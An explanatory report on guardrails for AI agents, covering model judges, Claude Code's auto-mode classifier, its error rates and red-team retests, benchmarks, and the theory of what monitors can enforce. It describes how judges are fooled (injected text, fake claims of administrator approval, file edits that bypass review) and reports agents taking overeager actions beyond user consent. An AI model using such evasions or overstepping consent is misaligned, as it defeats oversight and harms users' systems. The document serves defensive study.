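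Developers can also give a judge their own policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the material to classify, and a general-purpose model can do the same job with the policy in its prompt. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters, using scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden once the manager has withdrawn it. A judge that always allows refunds, or always blocks them, gets half of the cases wrong.

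The test contained 80 permitted and 80 forbidden requests. Qwen3Guard allowed all the permitted ones, but also 72 of the forbidden ones. Two judges that read the policy, gpt-oss-safeguard and the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B, got all 160 right. Nemotron, another general-purpose model, allowed 58 forbidden requests even though it also read the policy.

On a harder set of 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, the two best judges diverged in accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, with one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. The safeguard model was right 84.2% of the time, mostly because it denied 174 of 767 permitted requests. In one case, it denied an employee's request to see an expense claim she had submitted, because it missed that the policy gave her access indirectly. Requiring both judges to agree removed the single wrong approval but blocked another 171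 permitted requests.

The correct answers for this harder set came from policy engines, which are ordinary programs that compute permissions from stored rules. A company that keeps its permissions in such an engine can query it directly and use the judge only for requirements that can't be expressed in the engine.

Jing and colleagues also found that a judge can seem strict when it is actually failing to return decisions. When they asked the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B to give its findings and evidence along with its decision, it returned no usable decision for 117 to 124 of the 160 requests, depending on the run. The software blocked all of those requests, so counting only blocked attacks would have credited the judge for its failures. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer readable, although some decisions were still wrong.

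The remaining mistakes often concern permission and context. In *StepGuard* (2026), a model checks each tool call before it runs. Overlooked malicious intent accounted for 19.8% of the model's misses. Misunderstood tools, authorisation or privacy limits, and risks that build up over several steps accounted for 17.5% each. The model also sometimes reacted to a sensitive-sounding tool without properly checking whether the user had authorised the call.

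### How much should the judge read?

The user's request often determines what is allowed. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that test the security of computer systems for clients who specify which systems the agent may touch. Professional testers labelled 4,897 tool calls and found that 7.7% went outside the client's limits. The researchers gave eight judge models different amounts of background, from a general policy alone to the complete record of the agent's work.

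They scored each judge by its F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of blocked calls that really were violations, and recall is the share of violations that the judge blocked, or 100% minus the miss rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall fell to nearly zero when the judges had only the general policy, because that policy didn't identify the systems that were off limits for the job. The best judge, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, reached an F1 of 0.66 when it had more background. The human experts reached 0.78 when measured against one another. Perfect agreement with the labels is therefore an unrealistic target, but the best judge still scored well below the people it would replace.

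Giving the judge everything has drawbacks too, so developers have to choose what to leave out. Longer inputs cost more, and web pages or files that the agent has read may contain text meant to mislead the judge. The agent's own explanations may also mislead it, since a model that has chosen a bad action may produce a convincing argument for it.

### Auto mode: which actions reach the judge

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a model judge. It launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would use it from 14 August.

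Judging every action would be slow and expensive, so the harness sorts them first. Anthropic's account of the design describes three tiers:

1. The harness immediately allows tools that only read or search, along with commands that match the user's own narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. It suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.
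2. It also allows the agent to create and edit files inside the project. Developers can inspect these changes later in their version control system, which records each change to the code.
3. Everything else goes to the judge, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, that outputs a single token for whether to block the action, yes or no. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model receives the same input with a different final instruction, which tells it to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions never reach this slower stage. When one does, the system can reuse nearly all of its earlier processing of the input.

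The sorting can also miss destructive commands. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through, for example when a permitted script accepts an option that the rule's author didn't anticipate. A setting added later sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds a short wait for each one.

### Why the agent's explanations are withheld

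In the original design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes all of the agent's explanations and its tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent might write that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, or that a server certainly belongs to the user, and a classifier that read this could accept it. Anthropic also removes tool results because they are the most likely place for injected instructions. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

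Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When these included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. In the ScopeJudge tests, judges that weren't shown the user's request made the opposite error and allowed almost every violation. A plausible reason for the difference is that under auto mode's instructions, whatever the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised, while ScopeJudge's general policy set only a minimum standard.

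Because tool results are left out, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March and has since added some facts from sources other than the agent. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier now also reads the project's instruction file, and the harness checks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it.

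When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so anything the first agent asks for would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, and reviews that agent's actions again before the result goes back. If it finds a problem in the second review, it adds a warning to the result but doesn't withhold it.

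### Rules, exceptions and consent

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with slots for the user's policy. Users describe which code repositories, storage and web domains they trust, and they can add to the rules on what to block or allow. They write all of this in prose, and Anthropic recommends describing the infrastructure as they would to a new engineer. By default, the classifier treats only the current project and the places that project was already connected to as trusted.

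The rules apply in a fixed order:

1. Hard blocks apply whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets outside the trusted environment.
2. Soft blocks cover risky actions that a user might legitimately want, such as a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project.
3. Exceptions lift a soft block for routine cases, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.
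4. Explicit consent lifts a soft block if the user's message describes the exact action the agent is about to take.

In the shop example, a hard block might forbid sending one customer's data to another. A soft block might stop refunds on orders the customer didn't mention, until a staff member writes "refund orders 1182 and 1190 as well". A general instruction like "Sort out this customer's complaint" would not lift the soft block.

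A case at Anthropic shows why such a policy needs judgement. A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role that included this access but also gave full administrative control of the account. To recognise the problem, the classifier had to compare the purpose of the request with everything else the role would allow.

Whether auto mode allows a call depends heavily on the user's consent. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, used an instruction in the system prompt to make an agent propose calls, and auto mode blocked some of them. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is largely by design, but it means the classifier gives little protection against a user who asks for the wrong thing.

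Users can also set limits during a conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed this". The classifier treats that as a reason to block, and the agent cannot lift the limit by deciding that the condition has been met. But the harness doesn't store the limit as a rule, so the limit is lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and omits the message. For a limit that must always hold, Anthropic advises a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces before the classifier runs.

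### What happens after a denial

A blocked agent can keep working. It receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way to proceed and not to work around the block. A wrong denial therefore often requires only one retry. In most sessions, the denial now names the rule the agent broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", but includes no written explanation.

After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the harness asks the user to approve actions again. This limits how many variations of a blocked action an agent can try. In March, Anthropic's software ended the run at this limit if no user was present. The current version keeps blocking the rejected actions but lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer guarantees that a person takes over.

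The user can open a list of recently denied actions and allow the agent to retry one. If the classifier keeps blocking the same harmless action, it probably lacks information about the company's systems, and the user can add the missing entry to the trusted environment.

### Published error rates

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. The first set contains ordinary tool calls from its own employees. The second contains overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contains attempts to send data out, which Anthropic generated for the test.

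| Set of actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only the actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it cannot catch any that the filter let through. It can reduce false blocks by releasing actions flagged by mistake, but it adds a miss whenever it releases an action that should have been blocked.

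The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic collected the cases. The collection left out any overeager action that nobody noticed, and such actions may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

To see what the rates mean in practice, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous and 9,980 are harmless.

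- dangerous actions that run: 17% of 20 = 3.4
- dangerous actions stopped: 83% of 20 = 16.6
- harmless actions blocked: 0.4% of 9,980 ≈ 40

The second model allows about 3 dangerous actions and blocks about 17, but it also blocks about 40 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten blocks are mistakes. Given the confidence interval for the miss rate, it could allow from about 2 to 6 dangerous actions.

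The fast filter alone would have let through only about 1 dangerous action, but it would have blocked 848 harmless ones. In this example, adding the reasoning stage prevents about 800 interruptions but lets through about 2 more dangerous actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an action can do. It may suit a developer whose work is easy to restore, while a company whose agent can delete customer records may prefer the interruptions.

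The result also depends on the assumption that 20 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous. If 200 were dangerous, 34 of them would run, and most denials would be correct. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto from mid-May 2026 onwards included at least one denial, but this figure doesn't distinguish correct denials from mistakes.

### Consent read too broadly

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked an agent to "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed set of code changes). When the agent tried to force-push, the classifier treated the request as permission, although cleaning up a pull request doesn't necessarily involve overwriting its history. In other cases, the classifier treated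 the user's earlier approval of a similar action as general permission.

The shop's judge could make the same mistake. Suppose a staff member approves a refund for a broken kettle, and the agent then proposes refunds for two other items in the order. The judge finds a genuine approval from the right person, but it still has to work out whether that approval covered the other two items, and the text may not settle that. Anthropic tried to fix this problem by rewriting the classifier's prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm.

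The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. "You can force-push" is no longer enough to lift the block, because the user has to name the branch. The approval normally covers only that one action. Other defaults have become looser. In March, the actions to block included pushing directly to a project's main branch, which the classifier now allows unless the content breaks another rule. The March error rates therefore describe an earlier policy and an earlier model, since the default classifier has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

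### Retests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

In its August announcement, Anthropic compares auto mode favourably with human reviewers and also reports tests by two outside firms. It worked with both firms and published the results itself.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received. The miss rate across both groups of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

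The results on the withheld attacks are more informative than the combined figure, which includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught, so the changes also helped against unfamiliar attacks. The 7% comes from Apollo's deliberately malicious attacks and the 17% from 52 overeager actions by an agent trying to help, so the newer figure does not replace the older one.

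Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the classifier itself works, because even without auto mode only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, so the sample is better treated as 72 scenarios with no successes, and as many as 4% of similar scenarios could still work.

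Anthropic reported that attacks on OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review. This suggests that an automatic reviewer can stop many injected actions when the agent itself is more vulnerable. The figures may be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published them.

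In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) found the results encouraging but wanted more independent confirmation. Judges can also be attacked. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley describes a researcher's successful attacks on auto mode in small samples in August 2026 and argues that isolation is the real security boundary.

### AmPermBench: an independent test with unclear requests

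When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it had too little information about the environment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested those conditions in April, without Anthropic's involvement, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The wording ranges from an exact command to a hint such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each environment contains similar items that the agent must leave alone, such as another user's job with nearly the same name. For every request, the researchers decided in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

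The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside its authority. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%.

| Actions | Forbidden actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
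| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits show a weakness in how auto mode sorts actions. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it opened the project file that listed them and removed the entries directly. Auto mode treats an edit inside the project as routine, so the classifier never reviewed the change. The agent used the tool that was available and was not trying to avoid the check. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode still exempts most edits in the working directory from review, so this gap matters for teams that keep operational data in project files.

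The gap explains only part of the result, because the classifier also missed seven in ten of the forbidden actions it did review. It tended to stop commands that affected many items and allow precise ones that affected a single wrong item. Ji and colleagues suspect that it was reacting more to the size of an operation than to the user's authority over each item, although the mix of tasks accounts for part of the pattern. To check authority properly, the classifier would often have needed to know who owned a job or a branch, but the harness withholds the tool results that contain this information.

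Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81.0% miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. Tasks that involved removing stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the miss rate would be 64% (37 of 58). The study used one agent model and ran each request once. A language model labelled the actions, and its labels matched a human's on 44 of the 50 that the researchers checked.

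Even so, AmPermBench is the strongest evidence here on how the original classifier handled vague requests, and it supports Anthropic's own explanation of the classifier's typical misses. Auto mode benefited users only slightly in this test. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks. Anthropic has since tightened the consent rules and given the classifier more information, so the classifier's error rates may now be lower.

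### Harm that the command doesn't show

A judge that reads only the user's request and the agent's command can't tell a dangerous action from a safe one when the text is the same for both. For example, a developer might ask an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program, and the agent runs the usual command, `make clean && make`. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what that command deletes, which may be temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

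For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The agent caused the harm in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without any approval system, and in 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode with a Chinese open-weight model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the test measures Anthropic's design more than its models.

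The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox first and records what changes. The second model, the judge, then receives a short report, for example that a database has shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
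| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, a cautious judge could prevent much of the harm, but only by blocking most of the safe twins too. Predicted effects didn't reduce those false blocks, because a prediction doesn't establish what the tool will do. Only the observed effects let the judge distinguish harmful actions from their safe twins. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and judge models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. A decision typically took about three seconds, roughly as long as without the report.

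Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so the researchers disabled network access there. A program could detect the sandbox and avoid harmful actions until it runs elsewhere, and neither of their benchmarks tested for this. The shop couldn't use this method for refunds unless the payment service offered a test mode, because a trial refund would otherwise send real money.

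## What can a guardrail guarantee, and what can it only make likely?

The shop's owners can be certain that their agent never refunds a customer more than $200 in a day, as long as every refund passes through the check and the records are correct. They can't be as certain that it never emails confidential material, because that check relies on a model's judgment, which is sometimes wrong. At best, they can limit how often the model errs. Even ordinary code cannot enforce some requirements that sound simple.

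### Safety properties

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed monitors that check a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. The analysis predates language models but applies to any guardrail that works this way. Such a monitor can use information about what the program has done and is about to do, but not about what it will do later or would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that, whenever it is violated, is violated at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterwards. The daily cap is a safety property because a refund that brings the day's total to $201 breaks it at that step.

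In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows every message until that happens, then blocks all later ones.

A promise that every customer eventually gets a reply is not a safety property, because a monitor can never detect that it has been broken. However long a customer has waited, a reply may still come. Secrecy is hard to enforce for a different reason. Whether an email reveals a secret can depend on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't see that from a single run. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all email once the agent has opened a confidential file.

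Adding a deadline turns the promise of a reply into a safety property, since "every customer gets a reply within an hour" fails at a definite moment. The monitor still can't enforce it, because it can stop the agent but can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later added this distinction to the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop's guardrail can prevent a refund call, but it can only observe time passing, or a web search that the model provider has already run on its own servers.

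### Edit automata: holding an action back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress an action and insert it later.

Suppose the shop requires that a confirmation eventually follows every refund. An edit automaton would hold the refund until the agent writes the confirmation, then release both in that order. If the agent never writes one, the automaton never releases the refund, so the shop's rule still holds.

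This works only if the agent can carry on without the result of the refund. An agent that needs the payment reference to write the confirmation couldn't continue. A harness may pause the whole run for staff approval, but that doesn't help either, because a paused agent can't write anything.

### Ray's theorem: actions that nobody can undo

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a guardrail can enforce if it must answer each proposed call at once and nobody can undo an action it allows. A good guardrail of this kind, which Ray calls a gate, meets two conditions:

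- It is sound: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go through never break the policy.
- It is transparent: if everything the agent proposes complies with the policy, the gate changes nothing.

Blocking every call is sound but not transparent, and allowing every call is transparent but not sound. The theorem establishes when a gate can be both. The policy must be a safety property, and the gate must have enough information and memory to recognise the first forbidden step. In symbols, for any policy P that at least one sequence of actions satisfies:

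P is enforceable ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

The terms have these meanings:

- P is the policy, written as the set of all endless sequences of actions that comply with it.
- Good(P) is the set of finite sequences that do not yet contain a violation.
- T is the set of tests the gate can run on data, such as whether two names match or a total exceeds 200.
- Π is a list of yes-or-no facts from outside, such as whether the customer has passed the identity check. The theorem assumes that these are always correct.
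- RA[T; Π] covers everything that a register automaton can recognise with those tests and facts. A register automaton is a simple program with a fixed set of states, a few storage slots and running totals, for example one per customer.

One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would lead to a violation. The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. If P is not a safety property, there is a forbidden endless sequence whose every beginning could still continue into a compliant one. At each step, the actions so far form such a beginning, so transparency requires the gate to allow the next action, and it ends up allowing the entire forbidden sequence.

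The daily cap passes the test. The gate adds up each customer's refunds for the day as s and blocks a refund of v dollars if s + v > 200, so it blocked the $120 refund after $100 had gone out. The date has to come from a trusted clock, or the agent could get around the cap by supplying a different day.

A transparent gate can't guarantee the confirmation rule. When the agent proposes a refund, the gate has to allow the call, because blocking it would be wrong if the agent was going to send the confirmation. If the agent then never confirms, the shop has broken its rule and the gate can't retrieve the money.

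The shop can often replace such a requirement with one that a gate can enforce. For example, after a refund, the gate could block every other action until the agent has sent the confirmation. Schneider gives a similar rule for a seller who has taken a customer's payment, but notes that the seller can simply stop acting. A more practical solution is to have the refund function send the confirmation, so the agent doesn't have to.

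Ray also considers whether software can check a policy before anyone uses it, for example to see whether its rules could ever block anything. No program can do this for every policy if the rule language has two counters that can rise and fall and that rules can test for zero. Such a language can imitate any computer program, so checking a policy becomes as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. The check is always possible, though it may be slow for a large policy, in a narrower language where totals only grow and rules compare them only with fixed limits. This narrower language can still express daily caps, rate limits and identity checks.

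### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

The theorem assumes that the facts in Π are correct, but a model judge can get them wrong. Many judges give a risk score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the guardrail blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

Suppose the shop's judge rates each email "low", "medium" or "high". Of the emails that reveal confidential material, it rates 10% low, 30% medium and 60% high. Of the acceptable emails, it rates 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high.

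| Rule | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block "high" | 40% | 5% |
| Block "high" and a random half of "medium" | 25% | 12.5% |
| Block "high" and "medium" | 10% | 20% |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% |

These points lie on the ROC curve, which gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. Each rating has a ratio, which is its share among forbidden emails divided by its share among acceptable ones. Here the ratios are 12 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 0.125 for "low". By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, a guardrail reaches the curve by blocking the rating with the highest ratio first, then the next highest.

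Ray applies the lemma to guardrails. Let I be the information available before the action runs, and let roc_I(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule using I can achieve with a miss rate of at most β. No threshold, vote among judges or software wrapper based only on I can have a false-block rate below roc_I(β) while keeping its miss rate at or below β. If the shop's wrapper uses only the three ratings, it can't reduce misses to 10% without blocking at least 20% of acceptable emails.

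The email contains more information than the rating, so a second model that rereads the email may do better. But if the email doesn't reveal whether the recipient is the shop's accountant, more reasoning won't settle the question, and the shop would have to supply the recipient's role. Caper's sandbox reports similarly helped Wu and colleagues' judge by adding facts missing from the command. The curve describes the best possible use of the information, and a real judge may do much worse.

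One of Ray's experiments used 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and text, but in one version the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from untrusted tool output. A judge given only the call could do no better than guess which version was unauthorised. When the judges were also given the source, one with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, never distinguished between the two versions.

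How many violations a judge misses at a given false-block rate also depends on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, which filters harmful content, missed 15% of the violations in a set of 60 labelled tool calls and 46% of the injected goals in AgentDojo. Its false-block rates were similar, at 9% and 10%.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target, without assumptions about how the judge's scores are distributed.

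1. Collect n forbidden actions and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, δ.
3. Calculate (n + 1) × δ and round down to a whole number, k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and block every action that scores at or above it.

With 39 forbidden emails and a target of 10%, k is 4. If the next forbidden email comes from the same pool as those 39, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The judge misses the email only if its score takes one of the lowest four places, which has a 4 in 40 chance, or 10%.

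With too few examples, the method can certify only a guardrail that blocks everything. With 15 forbidden emails and a 5% target, the calculation gives 0.8, which rounds down to zero, so no score can serve as the threshold. The shop needs at least 19 examples for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

When a conversation has many calls, each call needs a stricter limit on the risk of a miss. If misses are independent and the judge misses 5% of forbidden calls, an agent that makes 20 forbidden attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). Ray therefore divides the target by the number of calls. To keep the risk for a 20-call conversation below 5%, the shop has to calibrate each call to 0.25%, which takes at least 399 examples. The shop can avoid this division by calibrating on whole conversations, if future conversations resemble the recorded ones.

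The certificate describes an average over all the samples the shop might have collected. It doesn't guarantee that the threshold from this particular sample meets the target, and it doesn't limit false blocks.

Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, including 35 attackers' goals. Each calibration could use only about half of those 35, so at a target miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything. At 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. At 20%, it missed about 14%, but the upper bound on that estimate was 26%, so Ray couldn't confirm that the judge had met the target.

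These judges received only instructions, with no record of the agent's earlier actions. On the 60 labelled tool calls, with a target of 10%, a judge that could distinguish the two classes blocked far fewer acceptable calls. The 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3% of acceptable calls, the 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%, and the smallest judge blocked all of them.

An attacker can also invalidate the certificate by disguising forbidden actions so that they no longer resemble the examples. Ray tested this by adding a short claim to the text the judges read that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were inconclusive.

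If no permitted disguise can raise the miss rate by more than η at any threshold, the risk for a conversation of H calls is at most

δ + H × η

If the target is 5% and η is one percentage point, the limit rises to 25% over 20 calls. Testing a few disguises gives only a lower bound on η, and Ray lists how to find a reliable upper bound as an open problem. The shop's refund cap doesn't have this weakness, because the code compares numbers and a claim of approval doesn't affect the result.

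### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Developers often test a judge by having it score recorded calls that an agent made with no guardrail in place. This shows how well the judge distinguishes forbidden calls from acceptable ones, but not what the agent would have done if a call had been blocked.

Ray proves that runs recorded without a guardrail, together with the judge's scores, are not always enough to calculate how many acceptable actions a guardrail must block to prevent every violation. Suppose two agents each try to refund a stranger's order. Without a guardrail, both refunds would go through and the recorded runs would be identical. But if a guardrail blocked the refunds, one agent might apologise to the customer and stop, while the other might try a different order number.

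In a small artificial model, a guardrail blocks fewer acceptable proposals if it remembers earlier decisions. After a block, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same score. That proposal is forbidden 60% of the time if the blocked call had a high score, and 2% of the time if it had a low one. With the risk of a violation limited to 5% per run, the best guardrail that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run. A guardrail that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

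Ray also ran a live prompt-injection test on AgentDojo, with a small Qwen model as the agent. Each setting covered 949 runs.

| Guardrail | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped more attacks because its guardrail blocked most of what the agent tried to do. With the larger judge, the drop from 45 successful attacks to 30 could be due to chance. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guardrail, yet the stricter setting blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

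A separate comparison matched 389 runs with and without each guardrail. With the stricter setting, 34 attacks succeeded only when the guardrail was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. In those 5, blocking one call had led the agent to take different steps, and a different attack then worked. With the lighter setting the numbers were 29 and 22, so it led to about three-quarters as many successful attacks as it prevented.

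Blocking can also help an agent get a better result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports one case where rule-based checks improved both safety and task success, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted records and made the task impossible to complete. Hong and colleagues saw a similar gain. To find out which effect to expect, a developer has to run the same tasks with the guardrail on and off.

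### What the proofs assume

Ray's paper is a single-author preprint, described as the extended version of a paper under review. Most of its mathematical tools are well established, including the Neyman–Pearson lemma and conformal calibration, and its contribution is to work out how they apply to agents. The theorem about gates rests on a written proof, and the experiments do not test it. The live test does show that blocking can create new attacks, but it used a weak agent that completed only a quarter of its tasks, so its percentages are poor evidence about current frontier models.

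The guarantees also cover less than a user might expect. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), monitors such as AgentSpec and Agent-C give guarantees for one step or a short series of steps, and no existing system reliably extends them to whole tasks at scale. An agent could make only permitted calls and still give the customer the wrong refund. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) adds that proving a guardrail ran does not establish safety.

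A proof also covers only the policy as written. Schneider points out that the rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. The shop's cap has the same limitation. If the cap counts only refunds and the agent can also issue store credit, the agent can give a customer $500 in credit without breaking the rule.

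## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

A person can answer questions that neither code nor a model judge can, such as whether anyone still needs an old branch. Many harnesses therefore wait for the user to approve an action before taking it. This helps only if the user reads the request and understands what the action will do. In one study, 1,053 paid testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, and those who had already answered many requests stopped a smaller share.

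### Prompts, saved rules and modes that skip prompts

In the Manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent can read files and run a few read-only commands, such as listing a directory, without asking. Before the agent edits a file, runs a test or executes any other command, the harness shows the user the request. The user can approve it once or allow that kind of action from then on. Other settings reduce the number of requests but require something else from the user.

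| Setting | What runs without a prompt | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Reading files and a fixed set of read-only commands | Judge each edit and command as it comes up |
| Accept Edits mode | Also file edits, and commands that move or delete files in the working directory | Review the changes afterwards and judge the remaining commands |
| Saved allow-rule | Every later command that matches the rule | Foresee everything the rule will cover |
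| Bypass mode | Almost everything | Accept the risk or isolate the machine |

A saved rule can cover far more than the action that led to it. Suppose a developer at the shop approves a Python script that runs some tests, then clicks "don't ask again". Claude Code may offer a rule that allows Python to run any script, according to the security company UpGuard (2026). Months later, the same rule could let through a script that deletes customer records. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the agent OpenCode saves narrower rules. A lasting approval for a commit covers `git commit` with any arguments, but not `git push`.

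Users can also write rules that forbid actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A ban on `git push` therefore holds even if another rule allows every git command. This order also means that a user can't forbid all pushes except those to a test branch.

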